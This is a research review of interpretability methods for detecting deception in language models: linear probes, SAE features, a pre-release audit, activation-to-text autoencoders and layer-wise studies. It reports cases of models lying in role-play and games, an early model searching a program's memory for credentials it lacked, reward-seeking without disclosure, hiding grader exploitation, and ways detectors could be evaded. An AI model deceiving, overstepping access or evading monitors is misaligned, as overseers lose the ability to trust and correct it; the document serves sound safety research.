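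Role-play is another difficulty, because researchers often elicit deception by giving models a part to play. In one test scenario, the model is a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also wrote stage directions about its posture and steady voice. It may have been performing a role rather than deceiving anyone, like an actor who says something false on stage. When the researchers asked Gemini who would likely write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

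A prompt can also change what the model treats as true. When the researchers used a system prompt to tell Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. But in the role-play scenarios, Gemini nearly always gave its real identity once they told it to stop role-playing. If the system prompt changed the model's "belief", its claim to be Qwen is false but not a lie.

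Researchers could try to detect statements the model knows are false instead of deceptive intent, but they would still have to establish what the model believes in that context. They could also take labels from the model's written reasoning, since a written plan to mislead the user is strong evidence of deceptive intent. However, a detector built on such examples might only recognise written plans, which people can already find by reading the reasoning.

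### Probes trained on instructed dishonesty

Several later papers build on a linear probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) follows their approach and describes the training data as 306 contrasting pairs. Both halves of a pair contain the same true statement, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. One half begins with an instruction to be honest, and the other tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The researchers pick the layer that best separates honest from deceptive examples on a separate dataset, and average the probe's scores over all the tokens of a reply.

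Because the statements are true in both halves of the training data, the probe learns how the model's activity changes when the prompt calls for dishonesty, not when the model lies. This change may partly reflect an aim to deceive, but it may also reflect the instruction itself or the character the model has been told to play.

The probe nevertheless did well on deception it had not been trained on. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues obtained AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. In one of their tests, the model works as a trader at a simulated company, receives an inside tip and may trade on it against company policy. If it does, its manager asks whether it had inside information. This is a better test than the training data because the model has a reason to lie beyond being told to. But, as Smith and colleagues point out, the prompt also gives the model an elaborate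 persona as a trading bot called Alpha, so the role-play problem remains.

A high AUROC can also hide a low detection rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on AI agents that use tools, and its probe for falsified claims had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2 per cent of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8 per cent of the runs that contained falsification. At 1 per cent it caught only 18.9 per cent. These figures flatter the probe, because the false-alarm rate counts single turns while the detection rate counts whole runs. If errors were independent, an honest run of 20 turns would set off at least one false alarm with probability

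1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33

even at the 2 per cent setting. Errors within a run are probably related, so the real figure may be lower.

The experiment can't show that the probe detects an agent's intention, either. A Gemini model produced the runs, but the researchers replayed them through GLM-4.7-Flash and read GLM's activity. The probe therefore detected something about how GLM represents a deceptive transcript. This could still be useful for monitoring, but like the harmfulness of a request, it is a signal the model picks up from text that someone else wrote.

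*The Truth Was Never Gone* raises a more basic objection to probes for truth. In ordinary training examples, the true answer is also the answer that the prompt prescribes, so a probe for one is a probe for the other. The two differ only when a prompt prescribes a false answer. Every label is then reversed, so the probe's AUROCs for the true answer and the prescribed answer must add up to 1. The paper cites a truth probe that scored an AUROC of 0.374 on prompted deception. The same probe would score 0.626 as a detector of the prescribed answer, so the low score doesn't show that the model has stopped representing the truth.

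### When the feature's label says "deception"

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether SAE features labeled as related to deception are active when a model lies. They adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads the opposing side. The model has that role and receives a transcript of earlier rounds, after which the other players demand to know its allegiance. If it answers truthfully, it will probably lose.

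All 38 models lied at least once, in 2 to 30 trials each. That is a low bar, since a model that lies 10 per cent of the time has a 96 per cent chance of lying at least once in 30 trials.

In a Gemma model, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. The researchers then strengthened and weakened more than 100 deception-related features in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but it kept lying about its role. The same tool could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so steering worked for some topics.

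These results are stronger evidence against the labels than against the idea that the model represents its own deceit. A feature that activates on novels about betrayal could well be labeled "deception", but there is no reason to expect it to activate when the model writes "I am a Liberal". Lying is also part of the game, so even a perfect detector of strategic deception might not activate. The study is small, and DeLeeuw and colleagues call the findings preliminary.

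An analysis without labels was more successful. On 149 insider-trading prompts, the overall pattern of SAE activity separated cases where a Llama model made the trade from cases where it refused. But making the trade doesn't require a lie, and the features that differed most were about quantities, securities regulation and trade execution. The pattern may simply distinguish text about carrying out trades from text about declining them.

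### A risky-code feature in a pre-release audit

Developers also read internal features when they audit a model before release. According to the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic chose SAE features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and awareness of being tested, then measured them on transcripts sampled during training. It flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1 per cent relative to a comparison set. Another Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts, removed those where the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept, and passed the most worrying ones to people for review.

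In one session, a user asked an early version of the model to fix a bug and submit a signed change. The model said it didn't have the credentials to sign, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then looked for credentials in places it should not have searched, ending with the memory of a running program. Anthropic analyzed this episode with an SAE trained at one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. A feature for unsafe and risky code activated intermittently and peaked when the model proposed reading the program's memory.

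The researchers tested the feature by steering the model along its direction. Both strengthening and weakening it reduced the searching for credentials. Strengthening it made the model stop, call the task unsafe and decline to continue, while weakening it led the model to try the task by ordinary means. If the feature stood for an aim to do something risky, strengthening it should have increased the searching. In some other settings, moderate strengthening did make the bad behaviour more common, but further strengthening made the model mostly refuse.

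Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative judgement of it. Strengthening the feature slightly may make the action more prominent, while strengthening it a lot may trigger refusal. If so, the feature is closer to a harmfulness signal for the model's own actions than to an intention. According to the system card, the SAE features gave no clear evidence that the model knew its actions were wrong, only that they might be unsafe or cross a boundary. The feature also doesn't explain why the model went ahead, though Anthropic speculates that the drive to complete the task outweighed the risk.

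The same audit included a stricter control than random directions. The researchers suppressed directions for awareness of being tested and compared the effect with that of suppressing directions built from unrelated sentence pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and leaving it. Suppressing test awareness moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, while suppressing the unrelated directions had smaller or non-significant effects. This shows that a signal users never see can affect the results of a safety test.

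### Translating activations into words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present another Anthropic tool, which doesn't need a list of concepts. One copy of the model turns an activation h into a short text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training minimises

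average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where V produces the text and R rebuilds the activation. Where an SAE would use a list of feature strengths, this tool uses a few sentences of English. The tools in the paper recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variance.

The paper applies this to a model's awareness of how it will be graded. Claude Opus 4.6 had a system prompt stating that even numbers earn a small reward, and the user then asked for a random odd number. The model always gave an odd number without the system prompt, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The explanations, again read at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, did mention that even numbers earn a reward.

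To check this, the researchers edited the explanations so that even numbers earned a penalty. They rebuilt activations from the original and edited texts and added the difference to the model's activity at the single token where the reward rule ends. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. The edit changed only whether even numbers were good or bad, so it could not have worked by promoting particular numbers. This is good evidence that the model's representation of the reward affected its answer. It is weaker evidence that the model aimed to get reward, because the prompt stated the rule explicitly.

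Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the model's behaviour on this prompt brittle. It changed with small details of the wording, and they could not reproduce it through the public version of the model. Their tool's explanations also often contain false details about the text, so the researchers trust broad themes that recur across tokens more than any particular claim. Because the tool is a language model, its explanations could also include inferences that go beyond what the activation contains.

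### What happens across the layers

Both Anthropic cases use readings from one layer, so neither shows how the signal develops across layers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their tool doesn't show how representations combine across layers, and another of their experiments suggests that this limitation matters. They examined a small Claude model that researchers had trained to exploit errors in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Explanations from a layer just before the midpoint referred to these scoring errors as a known phenomenon. Explanations from two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular habits but not the scoring system behind them.

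The researchers looked near the midpoint because earlier work had found a relevant feature there. In an ordinary audit, nobody would know this in advance, and a search at two-thirds depth could find some effects of the model's general aim but miss the aim itself.

*Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest equivalent to the layer-by-layer work on refusal. At each layer of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers computed the difference between mean activations on true and false statements, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie. The two resulting directions were nearly parallel in the early layers where they first became clear, perpendicular in the middle layers, and almost opposite by the later layers. The pattern held for many wordings of the instruction.

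The two directions could separate even if the truth signal never changed, so their separation doesn't show that the model turns truth into a lie. For example, the residual stream might hold one number for whether the statement is true and another for the answer the model is about to give. Lying would then reverse the sign of only the second number.

| Layers | Honest direction | Lying direction | Cosine |
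|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Middle | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Late | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | −0.8 |

The truth signal stays at 1 throughout, and the apparent rotation comes entirely from the growing answer signal. Yang and colleagues kept only trials in which the model followed its instruction, so the answers always differed between the two conditions. They could separate the explanations by having the model reply with arbitrary letters whose meanings change from prompt to prompt.

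The directions also rotated in the paper's control task, where the model had to say whether an object was to the left or right from another person's viewpoint. This task involves no deception, so a rotation can't be used as a sign of deceit, although it may show that the model is converting one answer into another.

Yang and colleagues also copied the average outputs of attention heads from lying runs into honest ones. Copying a handful of heads recovered most of the change in the answer and produced the rotation, while copying random heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the behaviour and the rotation have a common cause, not that the rotation causes the lie. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) also found that only a few heads matter for instructed lying in the same Llama model.

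### Deception without an instruction to deceive

The layer studies mostly rely on instructions or roles, so they trace how a model carries out a request to lie. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) instead put reasoning models in situations where deception is advantageous but nobody asks for it, including card bluffing and used-car sales. The state of the game or the car's list of defects determines whether a run is labeled honest or deceptive. Merrill and Srivastava also keep one honest and one deceptive run from the same starting point, so the prompt cannot explain the difference.

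They follow the decision through the text of the model's reasoning instead of through its layers. They generate 50 continuations from the point just before a sentence and 50 from the point just after it, then compare how many in each set end in deception. If the count goes from 10 to 30, the rate has risen by 0.4. They count any rise above 0.3 as a commitment to deceive. These commitments appeared in 58 per cent of one model's deceptive runs but only 16 per cent of another's, so many deceptive runs contain no clear moment of decision.

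Their labels still describe behaviour. In a maze game, for example, a guide earns more for a longer route, and any advice that doesn't follow a shortest path counts as deceptive, even though a small model may have misread the maze. Even so, these matched runs would be a much better starting point for tracing an intention through the layers than instructions to lie.

### The robustness tests that are missing

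Researchers have applied some of the refusal tests to intention features, mostly by testing probes. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that deception probes on Gemma 3 models were fragile when the style of the text changed. Training on varied styles raised the average AUROC on unseen styles to about 0.98, so the weakness came largely from the training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in their performance, more than the choice of layer or training data. Probes matched to a particular type of deception did better than any single probe, but the largest gains came from choosing the match after seeing the results.

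Interventions on attention heads provide a limited test of how the model responds to damage. Merrill and Srivastava found that replacing certain sets of heads, each under 10 per cent of the total, suppressed commitments to deceive, including in situations they had not used to choose the heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, such a set could contain about 100. Nobody appears to have checked whether backup components restore the deception, as dormant features can restore refusal.

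Probes and features can become unreliable after further training. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a 2026 study in which probes for deception fell to an average AUROC of 0.376 on unfamiliar material after reinforcement learning, although the training had not targeted the probes. The results varied widely across the four models. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during later training, which made it hard to trace changes in behaviour to changes in features. An "unsafe and risky code" feature that leads to refusal in one version of a model may therefore do something else in the next. Researchers still need to follow a feature and its effects through training, then check whether the same components produce the deception before and after.

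The SAE features in the audit also need to be checked for artefacts. Anthropic describes one SAE at one layer of one training snapshot, and doesn't report whether a second seed would find the same features. In one transcript, the plain-language explanations repeatedly mentioned a grader, but the SAE showed no feature for it. The researchers suspect the SAE was too small to have learned one.

Deception detectors also need a test that refusal detectors don't. A jailbreak comes from a user, so researchers can study it by changing the prompt. A deceptive model could itself make the detector less reliable, particularly if developers train the model on the detector's readings. Anthropic says it never used feature activations directly as a training signal. To find out how much such training would distort the readings, researchers could deliberately train a test model against a detector and check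 whether the model stops deceiving or only stops triggering the detector.
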